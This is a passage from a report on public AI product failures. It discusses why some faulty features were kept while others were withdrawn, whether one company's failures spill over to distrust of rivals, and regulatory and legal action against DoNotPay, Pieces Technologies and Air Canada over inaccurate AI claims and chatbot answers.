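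The stakes also don't predict how long a faulty product stays available. Bad legal advice can cost a business far more than a misspelt state, yet New York's chatbot stayed up much longer than Apple's feature. But Apple's errors had powerful victims. The BBC could see its name on a false headline and demand a correction, while a worker who lost tips because of the chatbot might never have learned why.

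Default placement clearly helps keep people using a product after an embarrassing failure. People kept seeing AI Overviews because they kept searching, whether or not they trusted the summaries. But default placement did not save Apple's feature, which also reached people automatically. The inconvenience of switching probably helped GPT-5, since moving to a rival meant leaving behind saved conversations and familiar habits. That inconvenience cannot have been decisive, because rival chatbots were free to try and many people already used several.

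Quick repair is a somewhat better explanation for why some products survived. OpenAI fixed its router within about a day and Google changed its summaries within weeks, while New York's chatbot still needed a warning two years later. But the decision to keep a product could instead be the cause of its quick repair, since companies put their best engineers on products they plan to keep.

How much a company would lose by withdrawing its product explains more of the outcomes. OpenAI could hardly abandon its flagship model, and Google believed its search business depended on AI. Meta could drop a demonstration, and iPhones worked well without news summaries. *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* (Stan, 2026) reports that in summer 2026 Google withdrew an AI feature from Google Earth after a day and Meta withdrew an Instagram photo tool after a week. Both companies could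 also do without these features. Six cases can't settle the matter, especially when the explanation was formed after the outcomes were known. But if it is right, a withdrawal mostly reflects the company's interests and is poor evidence of how much trust its users had lost.

### Spillover to other companies

Laboratory studies suggest that one AI's failure can damage the reputation of others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes work by Longoni and colleagues, who found that people generalised more from one AI's failure to other AIs than from one person's failure to other people. They call this algorithmic transference. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) summarises a related "one bad apple" effect, in which a poor algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

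The Reddit data show little sign that one company's failures reduce chatbot enthusiasts' trust in other companies' chatbots. Between late 2023 and late 2025, the negative share of posts about Anthropic's models fell from 49% to 27%, while negative posts about OpenAI's models became more common. If each OpenAI failure had lowered trust in all chatbots, opinion of Anthropic should have worsened too, unless something else more than offset the effect.

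Anthropic released Claude 4.1 in August 2025, two days before GPT-5 came out, and negative posts about Anthropic's models rose by 6.4 points over the next 55 days. Rahimzadeh and colleagues trace most of the rise to a bug that made the model perform worse in late August and to Anthropic's new weekly limits on use. The complaints they quote are about those problems, not about OpenAI.

OpenAI's odds on Polymarket fell while Google's rose, which is the opposite of spillover. This was unavoidable in a bet on which company would be best, but users who compare chatbots face a similar choice.

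The two kinds of evidence may describe different people. Someone in an experiment who knows only that "an algorithm" failed has little reason to think the next algorithm is different. People who post about Claude or ChatGPT know the brands and often use several. Most users are probably somewhere in between, and if someone has used only one chatbot, its failure may well reduce their trust in AI in general. Surveying the same people about several companies' chatbots before and after a public failure would test this, but nobody appears to have done so.

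### Legal action against exaggerated claims

Regulators have acted against a few companies that overstated what their AI could do. In the best-known case, DoNotPay advertised its chatbot as "the world's first robot lawyer". The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. An order made final in February 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, notify past subscribers, and stop claiming without evidence that its service performs like a real lawyer. The company did not admit wrongdoing.

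In September 2024 the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general alleged was probably inaccurate. The settlement required the company to disclose how it calculates such figures but imposed no fine.

Both companies had made claims that someone could check. American law generally treats vague praise as puffery, which no reasonable buyer takes literally, and a lawyer could argue that "expert in anything" is puffery too. This gives companies some reason to prefer grand claims to precise ones, which is unfortunate for users because they could compare a stated error rate with their own experience but can't easily test a comparison to a doctorate.

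A company may also be liable for what its chatbot tells a customer, regardless of what its advertising promised. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after the airline's chatbot wrongly said the passenger could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website, but the tribunal said customers had no reason to know that one part of the site was more reliable than another.
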